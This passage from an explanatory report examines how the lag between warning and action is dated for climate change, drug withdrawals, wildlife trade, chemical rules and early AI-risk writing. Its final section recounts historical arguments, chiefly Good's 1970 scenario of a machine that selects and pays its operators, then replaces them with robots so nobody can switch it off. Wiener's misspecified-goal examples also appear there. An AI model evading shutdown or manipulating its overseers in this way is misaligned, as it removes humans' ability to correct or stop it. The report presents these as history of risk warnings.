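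Some scientists continued to reject the consensus after that date, but Light, Theis and colleagues (2023) found in *Clouding climate science* that they do not form a coherent network among themselves. They would therefore hardly show up in a citation network, which is a problem only if consensus means unanimity rather than agreement among most of the relevant experts.

### The IPCC's wording

The IPCC's reports give a second way to date the consensus, since each includes a short statement on whether people have changed the climate. The probabilities in the table are the IPCC's definitions of its terms. The last two columns show the time from each report to the framework convention of 1992 and to the Paris Agreement of 2015.

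| Report | Finding on human influence | Years to 1992 | Years to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural, and clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more | 2 | 25 |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | −3 | 20 |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely (over 66%) caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | −9 | 14 |
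| 2007 | The same finding, now very likely (over 90%) | −15 | 8 |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely (over 95%) to be the main cause since the mid-twentieth century | −21 | 2 |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming is "unequivocal" | −29 | −6 |

The wording became stronger over time, moving from the balance of evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt. If only the highest standard of proof counts as a warning, governments signed the Paris Agreement six years before the warning.

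Experts agreed that human emissions would warm the planet well before they agreed that the warming could be detected. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences saw no reason to doubt that a doubling of carbon dioxide would change the climate. The framework convention came 13 years later. In 1990, the IPCC's scientists were certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect and would warm the planet, but they could not yet tell whether the warming had begun to show above natural variation. The ozone warning is usually dated to 1974, when chemists also had only a prediction about CFCs. Dating it to the year when scientists confirmed the damage would make the response look faster. To be consistent, the climate consensus belongs in 1979 or 1990 for most purposes. The 1995 date, based on detection, suits people who think a government should wait for visible effects.

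The reports may also lag behind the scientists, because governments approve the summaries line by line and the IPCC publishes only every five to eight years. Some readers then lagged behind the reports. When the European Environment Agency's editors drafted their 2001 volume, they left out climate change because there seemed to be too much legitimate controversy, even though the IPCC's 1995 statement was already several years old.

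### Public attention in 1988

Most accounts date wide public attention to 1988. On 23 June, during a severe US drought and heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen (not the Hansen who counted false alarms) told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming was a real trend. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day. A few days later, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and governments set up the IPCC later that year.

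In a 2007 review of American surveys, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers reported that the share of respondents who had heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 39% in 1986 to 58% in 1988. News coverage jumped at the same time. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 1992 that the extreme weather of summer 1988, more than any new finding, had turned an old scientific topic into a public one.

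These measures have weaknesses as ways to date a warning. People can hear of a problem without worrying about it, and the polls cover only one country. News coverage falls off after a peak, as Ungar had noticed by 1992, so a count of stories can give several dates for the same hazard. Political attention came earlier than public attention, since the 1965 report was advice to a president. That report came 23 years before the 1988 hearing, nearly six times as long as the interval between the hearing and the treaty.

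Companies may also have known earlier. The Conversation describes how Exxon's scientists told the company that burning fossil fuel would disrupt the climate, long before it gave millions of dollars to groups that misinformed the public. As with the unpublished asbestos studies, this matters more for judging the company than for dating a public warning.

Climate change gained public attention in 1988, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. They had the IPCC's cautious 1990 report, but the IPCC did not report evidence of a human influence on climate until 1995. The 4 years between 1988 and 1992 therefore measure how fast diplomats can negotiate a treaty when the public is paying attention.

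### Three treaties

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It commits states to keep meeting and to report their emissions. Developed countries agreed to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, requiring developed countries to cut theirs by about 5% on average from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It took effect only in February 2005, after enough countries had ratified it, and the United States never ratified it. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was the first national law to make a long-term emissions target binding on the government.

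The Paris Agreement of 2015 is broader than Kyoto but less strict. Nearly every country joined and must submit a plan, but each chooses its own target and is not obliged to reach it. Kyoto's second period ended in 2020, so no treaty now sets binding limits on individual countries' carbon dioxide emissions. The response dates from 1997 or 2005 if judged by binding limits, which covered only some of the world and then lapsed, or from 2015 if judged by participation. Paris has not yet produced enough emissions cuts to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that existing policies are projected to lead to 2.8 °C of warming by the end of the century.

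### World emissions in 2026

The outcome date for climate is the year world emissions start to fall and keep falling. The newest figures come close to identifying that year but do not establish it. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes.

There are several reasons to wait. *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (Carbon Brief, 2026) gives a range for the projection from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Much of the fall comes from oil, down 1.9% after the conflict with Iran closed the strait of Hormuz, while coal emissions are still rising slightly. The projection also leaves out land use. Peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, linked to a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific), will push total emissions to a record 43.3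 billion tonnes, from 42.8 billion in 2025. If land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen to about 42.6 billion.

Emissions have fallen before and then climbed to new highs. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) lists drops of 3.3% when the Soviet Union dissolved, 1.5% in the financial crisis around 2009 and 5.7% in the 2020 pandemic year. Glen Peters, a member of the Global Carbon Project's team, says a one-year drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) states that emissions have not yet peaked or begun a consistent decline. In 1982 it was similarly easy to mistake a temporary fall in CFC production for a peak.

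Comparing different editions of the yearly budget can also make a fall in emissions look like a rise. The 2025 edition put that year's fossil emissions at 38.1 billion tonnes, and the 2026 edition puts emissions for 2026 at 38.2 billion. But Carbon Brief explains that the 2026 edition also raised its estimates for past years by about 0.3 billion tonnes, largely because researchers now think that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide. Its revised figure for 2025 is a little under 38.4 billion, so its figures show a fall in 2026.

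Some of the response already works, judged against what would have happened without it. The Global Carbon Project's team estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the emissions growth that rising energy demand would otherwise have caused. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. A search for falling emissions would miss this effect, as it would miss the effect of the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides. How much of the effect is due to climate policy and how much to cheaper technology is a separate question, complicated by the fact that policy helped make the technology cheap.

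The remaining carbon budget gives a rough date for the harm. For an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C, the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 43.3 billion tonnes a year, that budget would run out in about three and a half years, around 2030. The budget for 2 °C is 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years. Carbon dioxide keeps accumulating until net emissions are close to zero, so if emissions peaked in 2026, most of the cuts would still have to be made.

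### Lead times for climate change

The table counts from four warnings to six events. The last row is censored, and its figures are minimums as of 2026.

| Action or outcome | From 1896, Arrhenius's paper | From 1965, harm named to a government | From 1988, wide public attention | From 1995, IPCC detects human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, 1992 | 96 | 27 | 4 | −3 |
| Kyoto Protocol agreed, 1997 | 101 | 32 | 9 | 2 |
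| Kyoto Protocol in force, 2005 | 109 | 40 | 17 | 10 |
| Britain's Climate Change Act, 2008 | 112 | 43 | 20 | 13 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 119 | 50 | 27 | 20 |
| World emissions begin a lasting fall | at least 130 | at least 61 | at least 38 | at least 31 |

Estimates of the lead time range from −3 years to at least 130, a spread of 133 years so far. The choice of warning date accounts for 99 of those years and the choice of action date for 34, which grows by one each year that emissions do not start to fall. Counting a binding limit on the whole world's emissions as the action would give the same minimums, because no such limit exists yet.

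Most of the spread in the estimates comes from counting from Arrhenius's 1896 paper. Without that column, the spread is 64 years. There is a good case for leaving out the 1896 date in comparisons with other hazards, because Arrhenius named no harm in the paper. With 1965 as the date of the first hypothesis, the first binding international limit came 32 years later, compared with 13 years for ozone. Both limits applied to developed countries first. Developed countries ended CFC production nine years after the Montreal Protocol, but world carbon dioxide emissions are higher today, 29 years after the Kyoto Protocol, than when governments agreed it.

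### Countries whose emissions have fallen

Some countries' emissions have already peaked. In the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025), fossil emissions in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, peak around 2005 and then fall, by about 1.5% a year from 2015 to 2024. That gives the group a lead time of about 40 years from the 1965 report and about 17 from the 1988 hearings. The timing is only weak evidence that the Kyoto Protocol caused the peak. The treaty entered into force in 2005, but its first limits did not apply until 2008, and the United States, the OECD's largest member, never ratified it.

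CSIRO counts 40 economies that cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while their output grew, up from 22 in the decade before. The 2025 edition counted 35, including Australia, Germany and New Zealand. The 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. India produces about 8%, and its emissions will rise by 4.4% in 2026.

The economist Parrique, in *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, objects that these counts include only what a country emits inside its borders, so a country that imports its steel and electronics looks cleaner than it is. Parrique used a database that traces emissions through trade to examine 35 of the 59 countries that cut fossil emissions while their economies grew between 2019 and 2025. The 59 are a longer list that includes some declines too small to be statistically significant. In nine of the 35, the carbon footprint of what people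 consumed rose between 2019 and 2024 although emissions at home fell. The rise was 24% in Luxembourg, 8% in Belgium and 3% in Australia.

Parrique's comparison includes methane and other gases that the original count left out. The figures for 2024 are also provisional, so a rise as small as Switzerland's 1% may disappear when they are revised. Even so, the objection removes about a quarter of the countries Parrique could check. It does not affect the world total, because one country's imports are another's exports.

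## What do studies find when the dates are fixed by a rule?

The lead times for ozone and climate change depend on arguments about particular dates. Researchers who study hundreds of cases can't argue about every date, so they set one rule for dating the warning and another for dating the action, and apply both to every case. This keeps them from choosing dates case by case and makes lead times comparable within the dataset. But they still have to choose the rules, and that choice can change the estimate a lot.

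### Medicines that left the market

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists, textbooks and journals for medicines that a regulator or manufacturer had withdrawn because of harmful side effects. Nearly all of the 462 withdrawals happened between 1953 and 2013. They dated the warning to the year of the earliest published report of the reaction that led to the withdrawal, and the action to the year of the first withdrawal in any country. The median lead time was 6 years.

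The table gives the medians in years, with the range that covers the middle half of the medicines in brackets.

| Interval | All 462 medicines | Medicines launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The 18 years in the bottom row are how long patients could take a medicine that regulators later judged too harmful to sell. This is not a lead time, because the count starts at the launch rather than at a warning. The 18 is more than the sum of the 8 and the 6 above it because the medians of two stages do not generally add up to the median of the whole.

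The rule for dating the warning tends to lengthen the lead time. If an article cited an earlier report, the researchers used the earlier date, and if a medicine had several harmful effects, they used the first report of any of them. Searching harder can therefore only lengthen the lead time, as it does when historians find precursors for older hazards. The rule for dating the action tends to shorten the lead time, because it uses the date when the first country withdrew the medicine. Only 43 of the 462 medicines left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in a single country. The first withdrawal is therefore a weak endpoint, since it gives the date when the fastest regulator acted, not the typical one.

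The lead time for the painkiller metamizole depends on which regulatory action is counted. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug 22 years later, in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India banned it in 2013, 61 years after the first recorded death, and some other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier study by the same team, applied a stricter rule to 95 medicines that regulators or makers had withdrawn because of deaths, counting the delay from the first reported death. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market within a year of that report, 15% in the second year and 47% later. The delay did not shorten consistently over sixty years, and at least 16 of the 95 were still on sale in some countries.

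The average time to withdrawal was 4 years when patients had died at normal doses and 13 years when they had died of overdoses. The longest delay was for the sedative phenobarbital, which Sweden withdrew in 1985, 56 years after the first report of a fatal poisoning. An overdose death gives less reason to ban a drug that is safe when taken as directed, so some of these long lead times may reflect a judgement about the drug rather than slowness.

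Both studies also leave out milder actions, such as adding a warning to the label, telling doctors to monitor patients, or limiting who may take the drug. When the diabetes drug troglitazone caused deaths from liver damage, Britain withdrew it, while the United States first changed the label to require more liver tests. A rule that counts only withdrawals misses that label change.

In 71% of the 462 withdrawals, the best evidence available was no stronger than case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. That share was 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last group had only 26 medicines. If regulators have come to expect better evidence, the time from first case report to withdrawal will be longer even if nobody is working more slowly.

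### Species that trade threatens

Eyal Frank of the University of Chicago and David Wilcove of Princeton studied 958 wildlife species, taking both dates from official lists. The warning was a species' identification as threatened by trade on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) assessment of how close species are to extinction and why. The action was protection under CITES, a treaty in force since 1975 that restricts international trade in the species it lists.

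Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019) reports that 62% of the species were protected up to 19 years after the warning or were still unprotected after as long as 24 years. Another 36% gained protection before they appeared on the Red List, so their lead times are negative. Some 28% of the 958 had no protection under the treaty.

The university's subtitle said that two-thirds of species waited "close to or more than two decades". That misreads the 62% figure, which would include a species that waited only two years. The longest waits were 19 and 24 years. Frank says, more carefully, that the process lags considerably behind the Red List in nearly two-thirds of cases.

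Princeton University suggests that the negative lead times may arise because the treaty's authorities had information that the IUCN lacked, or because the IUCN was short of staff. The treaty's rules may also explain some of them. Governments can list a whole group at once, such as the roughly 28,000 species of orchid, or list a species because it looks like another one in trade (Challender, Cremona and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*). A species can therefore gain protection before anyone has assessed it.

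The waits are long partly because governments decide on most new listings at meetings held about every three years. A species added to the Red List just after a meeting will normally wait about three years, even if every government supports listing it. Only member governments can propose a species, though campaign groups often draft the proposals. Well-known animals tend to get more support.

*The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* (2026) argues against comparing the two lists at all, because CITES is mainly a trade agreement and its lists should not be expected to match the Red List closely. This objection is weaker here because Frank and Wilcove counted only species threatened by trade. Still, governments may have left some species off deliberately rather than by oversight. Challender and colleagues warn that trade controls sometimes do harm, for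 example by removing a reason to conserve a species or by speeding up its harvest.

The share of threatened species found to be unprotected also varies between studies. Challender and colleagues applied their own criteria to the 2020 Red List and found 2,211 species that international trade probably threatens. CITES did not cover 904 of them, or 41%, compared with 28% in the earlier study. The researchers did not record how long any species had waited for protection.

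### Seventeen years in medical research

Medical researchers measure a similar interval, from a discovery to when patients benefit from it. This is often said to take 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the figure to three studies that had measured different things.

Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to its use in practice by adding up delays from separate studies of each stage. One of those delays ranged from 6 to 13 years, and using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues worked backwards through four generations of citations behind five advances in the care of newborn babies. Development took 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. The 17-year figure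 is therefore a sum of delays in the first study, a typical value in the second and a maximum in the third.

Morris and colleagues wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence. They suggested that long delays are hard to trace because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how high the averages can be. If they are right, the figure is partly a result of those limits.

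A review of 23 papers on the delay between medical research and its use found few that could be compared. Some studies measured from ethics approval to publication, others from publication to a clinical guideline, and only one ended with use in practice. The averages also hid wide variation. In a study of British guidelines, the median time from a research paper to the guideline that cited it was 8 years, but the range was 0 to 49. Doctors sometimes acted before the evidence was in, as when they gave the drug lidocaine to heart attack patients for 25 years without proof that it worked.

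The assumed delay affects the estimated return on research spending. One estimate put the return from the health benefits of British heart disease research at about 9% a year, assuming a 17-year delay between the research and the benefits. A 10-year delay would raise the return to 13%, and a 25-year delay would lower it to 6%.

In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) tried to set a common rule for dating the stages of research. They collected nearly 200 events that might mark a stage and cut the list to 11, including the first patient recruited, the main publication and regulatory approval. To be kept, an event had to have a clear date, matter to the process and be possible to find in ordinary records. These are sensible tests for warning and action dates too, though a date that is easy to find is not always the one that matters most.

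When the team updated the earlier review, they found that researchers agreed more about the end date than the start date. Researchers usually stopped counting when a drug was licensed, which is often well before most patients can get it. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) uses the vaccine race to show why start dates are difficult to choose. Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford had begun its research years before the pandemic, with a vaccine against a related virus. The work looks extraordinarily quick if the count starts in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence.

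### Why unfinished cases matter

A consistent rule for choosing dates does not solve the problem of censored lead times, which are still running because nobody has acted yet. Suppose researchers list eight hazards and count the years from the first hypothesis to the first binding limit. Four hazards got a limit, after 5, 8, 12 and 20 years. The other four still have none after 10, 15, 30 and 40 years.

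Averaging only the four finished cases gives 11.25 years. Including the other four, but treating their waits so far as final, gives 17.5 years. The true average is higher, but no one can calculate it until all eight hazards have limits.

Survival analysis handles this better. Statisticians developed it for problems such as how long patients live after a treatment, when some are still alive at the end of the study. The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses an unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it and then leaves it out of later steps. The share of hazards still without a limit after t years is

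S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one bracket for each year, up to t, in which some hazard gets a limit. In each bracket, d is the number of hazards that get one that year and n is the number still waiting just before. For the eight hazards, the steps are:

| Years since the warning | Still waiting (n) | Get a limit (d) | Share still without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
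| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 |

The number waiting falls from 7 to 5 between the second row and the third because one hazard got its limit at 8 years and another had a record only 10 years long. The estimated median is 20 years, the point at which the share first falls to half or below. The median of the finished cases alone is 10 years, so dropping the unfinished ones halves the estimate.

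SDS Manager, a company that sells software for managing chemical safety sheets, measured how long suppliers took to update the sheets after the EU had named a substance as one of very high concern. SDS Manager's *Chemical Industry Takes 20 Months to Update Safety Documents* reports a median delay of 609 days, but that median covers only the sheets that suppliers updated. Suppliers never updated the other 61.6%, so the median for all the sheets is not yet known and could be far more than 20 months. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its headline makes the industry look faster than its data do.

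The species study also includes cases that were still waiting. If all the unprotected species belong to the 62% that had to wait, about 45% of that group were still waiting, so an average over the protected species would leave out nearly half the group. In medical research, Morris and colleagues list a study of projects at an Australian hospital in which the upper figure for the time to publication was infinity when the results were negative or inconclusive, presumably because so many were never published. Climate change would also count as a case still waiting in a survival analysis if the action is a limit on the whole world's emissions.

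Survival analysis assumes that unfinished cases will behave like others that have waited as long, which is doubtful for hazards. Some warnings are false, and governments are right never to act on them. Some waits also end for reasons other than action on the hazard. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 medicines that companies had withdrawn for commercial reasons, but commercial and safety withdrawals are not always easy to tell apart. European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, while its manufacturer described the decision as commercial. A species can also die out before governments protect it. Statisticians call such endings competing events and estimate the chance of each one separately instead of counting the case as still waiting.

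Negative lead times also need separate treatment. A species protected before the warning never waited, so it does not belong in a calculation of waiting times. But leaving out the 36% of species in this group without mentioning them would make the treaty look slow, and counting them as zeros would make the typical wait look shorter than it is. The clearest approach is to report their share first and then estimate the wait for the rest.

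### Lists that contain only finished cases

All 462 medicines in the 2016 study have a complete lead time because the study included only medicines that had been withdrawn. Onakpoya and colleagues note that regulators withdrew fewer than 2% of the drugs that the United States approved between 1950 and 2011. Their 2015 study mentions other drugs, especially psychiatric ones, that reportedly caused deaths but stayed on sale, either because the benefits still seemed greater or because regulation was poor. The 6-year median is therefore the time to withdrawal for medicines that were withdrawn, and it cannot show how long a response to a typical warning takes. Many such warnings may never lead to a withdrawal.

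Survival analysis cannot correct for this, because it needs at least a record of the hazards still awaiting action. In the example of the eight hazards, a researcher who studied only those that governments eventually controlled would not know about the other four. The average would again be 11.25 years, and nothing in the data would show that it was too low. A researcher can avoid this by starting from the warnings, for example by listing every medicine whose first published report of a serious reaction appeared in 1980 and following them all.

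Choosing only finished cases can also create a false trend. Suppose that half of all warnings lead to action after 5 years and half after 25, regardless of when they are issued. A researcher in 2020 will find an average of 15 years for warnings from 1980. For warnings from 2000, the average will be 5 years, because only the fast half will have led to action, so the response will seem to have become three times as fast.

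The search cut-off probably also shortens the delays measured for medicines. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the later a drug's launch, the sooner the first report and the first withdrawal tended to follow, and they credited better monitoring. But their search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it had left the market within nine years, while one launched in 1955 could have taken 59. Monitoring may well have improved, but some of the shortening comes from the cut-off, which also lowers the 3-year median for drugs launched after 1960. For those drugs, the time from first report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten, even though the cut-off would tend to shorten it, so the real delay may have grown.

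### Newer studies of products and chemicals

Rimányi, Quick and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, studied three products that American companies had marketed heavily despite evidence of harm: cigarettes, sugar and prescription opioids. They measured the time from the first credible suspicion of harm to peak consumption, which is an outcome date. They also give a date for strong evidence, so the table can show lead times from both dates.

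| Product | First suspicion | Strong evidence | Peak consumption | Years from suspicion | Years from strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1912 | 1954 | 1963 | 51 | 9 |
| Sugar | 1957 | 2006 | 1999 | 42 | −7 |
| Prescription opioids | 1997 | 2011 | 2011 | 14 | 0 |

Rimányi and colleagues conclude that much of the gap was the time it took to gather enough evidence. The dates support this for cigarettes and opioids. For sugar, consumption peaked seven years before the large trial they cite, so people must have changed their habits on weaker evidence or for other reasons.

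The analysis includes only products whose consumption eventually fell for a sustained period. It leaves out alcohol, ultra-processed foods, firearms and social media, which the paper also lists as harmful. The range of 14 to 51 years therefore describes three eventual successes, and counting sugar as one of them sets a low bar, since its consumption fell by only 15%.

International comparisons are also biased towards hazards that reached a treaty. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) quotes United Nations figures for the time from the first scientific publication to global action. These are 13 years for ozone, 55 to 58 for mercury, the pesticide DDT and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, and up to a century for climate change. The ozone figure matches the time from the 1974 hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol. The climate figure presumably starts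 with Arrhenius, who did not identify any harm. A single rule can therefore still produce an uneven comparison if the "first scientific publication" is a warning for one hazard and a piece of physics for another.

In their own framework, Hocherman and colleagues instead count the response from the observed impact on the environment, so a government that acts on a prediction has a negative response lag. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (2026) includes four cases that also start when people first noticed the harm, before anyone knew which chemical was responsible: pesticides and birds, the ship-paint chemical tributyltin and molluscs, the painkiller diclofenac and vultures, and the tyre chemical 6PPD-quinone and salmon. Identifying the cause and restricting the chemical took from years to several decades. Counting from the identification of the cause would give shorter lead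 times, because it would leave out the search.

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, produced a much larger count in 2022. The Food Packaging Forum reports that it covered 1,109 chemicals that EU officials had regulated or were still regulating under REACH, the main chemicals law, and the labelling rules. The EEB added up the median times for each step and got 19 years and 3 months to restrict a dangerous chemical, and 22 years and 11 months to phase one out through authorisation, in which companies must apply for permission to keep using it.

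REACH came into force in 2007, only 15 years before the study, so no chemical could have spent 19 years in the process under that law alone. The 19-year total is an estimate for an imaginary chemical that takes the median time at every step. It could be too high or too low because, as with the medicines, the medians of the steps need not add up to the median of the whole process. If the EEB used only completed steps, its estimate would also leave out the slowest cases. The EEB campaigns for faster controls, but the clearest support for its complaint comes from the EU's own Ombudsman. According to the EEB's *EU delayed bans for dangerous chemicals*, the Ombudsman credited the EEB with first raising the alarm.

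The Ombudsman looked at a single step with a legal deadline. When a company applies to go on using a substance of very high concern, the European Commission has three months to draft a decision. AFP (2024) reported that it took 14.5 months on average and several years in some cases. Companies could keep using the substance while they waited. The law fixes both dates, so there is little room to dispute the delay, but the count starts only when a company applies, long after scientists first warned about the substance.

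## When was the first credible warning about AI?

The first credible warning that people could lose control of AI came in 1959 or 1960, if a warning only has to name a cause, a harm and a mechanism. If it also needs the support of many independent experts, it came in 2023. If it needs expert consensus, it has not come yet, because researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Writers often choose 1965, the year of a much-quoted paragraph, or 2014, the year of a popular book. Misuse, job loss and discrimination each have their own first warning.

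### Turing in 1951

Writers raised the idea of AI risk before anyone had built a computer. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, traces it to Samuel Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. Butler argued in *Darwin among the Machines* that people were creating their own successors and ought to destroy every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments about AI catastrophe, starts with this essay. Butler made clear what harm he feared, but he blamed machinery in general and gave readers nothing they could check.

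Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computing, wrote two relevant texts in 1951. In one, he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control. In the other, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he imagined people keeping the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the species would still feel greatly humbled, and that this "new danger" was a reason for anxiety. The first text is closer to a warning than the second, where the harm is to human pride, but it does not explain what the machines would do to people after taking control.

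### Good in 1959 and Wiener in 1960

I. J. Good had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war. In a 1959 report on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, Good argued that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good wrote that the result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, and that it was therefore important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

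This passage names a cause and a harm. It explains how machines could become powerful quickly, but not why they might be dangerous. The only evidence is the argument itself, and a technical report on perceptrons is unlikely to have reached anyone in government.

The 1959 text is also an example of how the dates of first warnings move earlier as people search. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* dates the idea to talks Good gave in 1962, after IBM had asked for an evaluation of the perceptron.

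Norbert Wiener gave a fuller warning in a lecture on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener (1960) first argued that a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing, so an off switch does not help operators who do not know in time that they need it.

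Wiener's other concern was the difficulty of stating a purpose correctly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A learning machine in charge of launching weapons would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

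Wiener also had some evidence from IBM's checkers program, which kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener took this to mean that the makers of such machines no longer had complete control over them.

The programmer was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who replied in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History quotes, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that only what people put into a machine comes out of it, apart from the occasional malfunction, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules.

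Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's main point. The bottle factory can ruin its owner without a will of its own, by doing exactly what the owner specified. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are close to what Wiener feared, since rules can derive a harmful step from a badly stated goal. The objection works better against Butler, whom Wiener had cited with approval, and against the idea that machines would want power for its own sake.

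Still, Samuel knew more than almost anyone about the program Wiener used as evidence, and he remained dismissive of the danger decades later. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, recalled that in 1952 Wiener had thought computers too limited to be dangerous in themselves. Samuel described the later worry as an almost paranoid obsession and judged the fears "largely unjustified". A historian writing in 1981 could reasonably have listed Wiener's article as a false alarm.

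Wiener's article meets four of the five tests of a credible warning, and it appeared where scientists and officials could read it. It lacked independent support because the best-placed expert publicly disagreed with it.

### Good's paper of 1965

Good's most famous text on the subject is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and even its date is a little uncertain. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good explains that the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The paper appeared in 1965.

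Good's paper opens by arguing for AI rather than warning about it: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

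That last clause is the warning, because it implies that people might not know how to control the machine and would have to rely on its help. But Good did not go on to describe what would happen if the machine were not docile. Elsewhere in the paper, he expected the machines to create social problems and perhaps solve them, and he thought people would fear, respect and perhaps even love them. Barrat suggests that Good wanted the machine to rescue people from dangers such as nuclear war, just as computers had helped to defeat Germany.

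Anyone who uses the paper as a warning therefore has to pick out one clause and set aside the first sentence. Some later writers have left out that clause. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the paragraph but stops before the condition about control, although MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) works on the danger of losing control of AI. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the clause in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* (available from The Decoder). He thought Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences.

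Good also predicted in the paper that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and none was. That gave readers in 2001 some reason to trust the rest of the argument less, though a hazard can be real even if it arrives later than predicted.

Good wrote a much better warning in 1970, asking for an association to study ultraintelligent machines and hoping that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Some had proposed switching off the power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots, so that nobody was left to switch it off. People therefore had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Good admitted that the chance of such a machine arriving soon might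 be small, but thought the consequences large enough to start the discussion. By Hill's reasoning about proof and the burden of acting, such a modest request needs only modest evidence.

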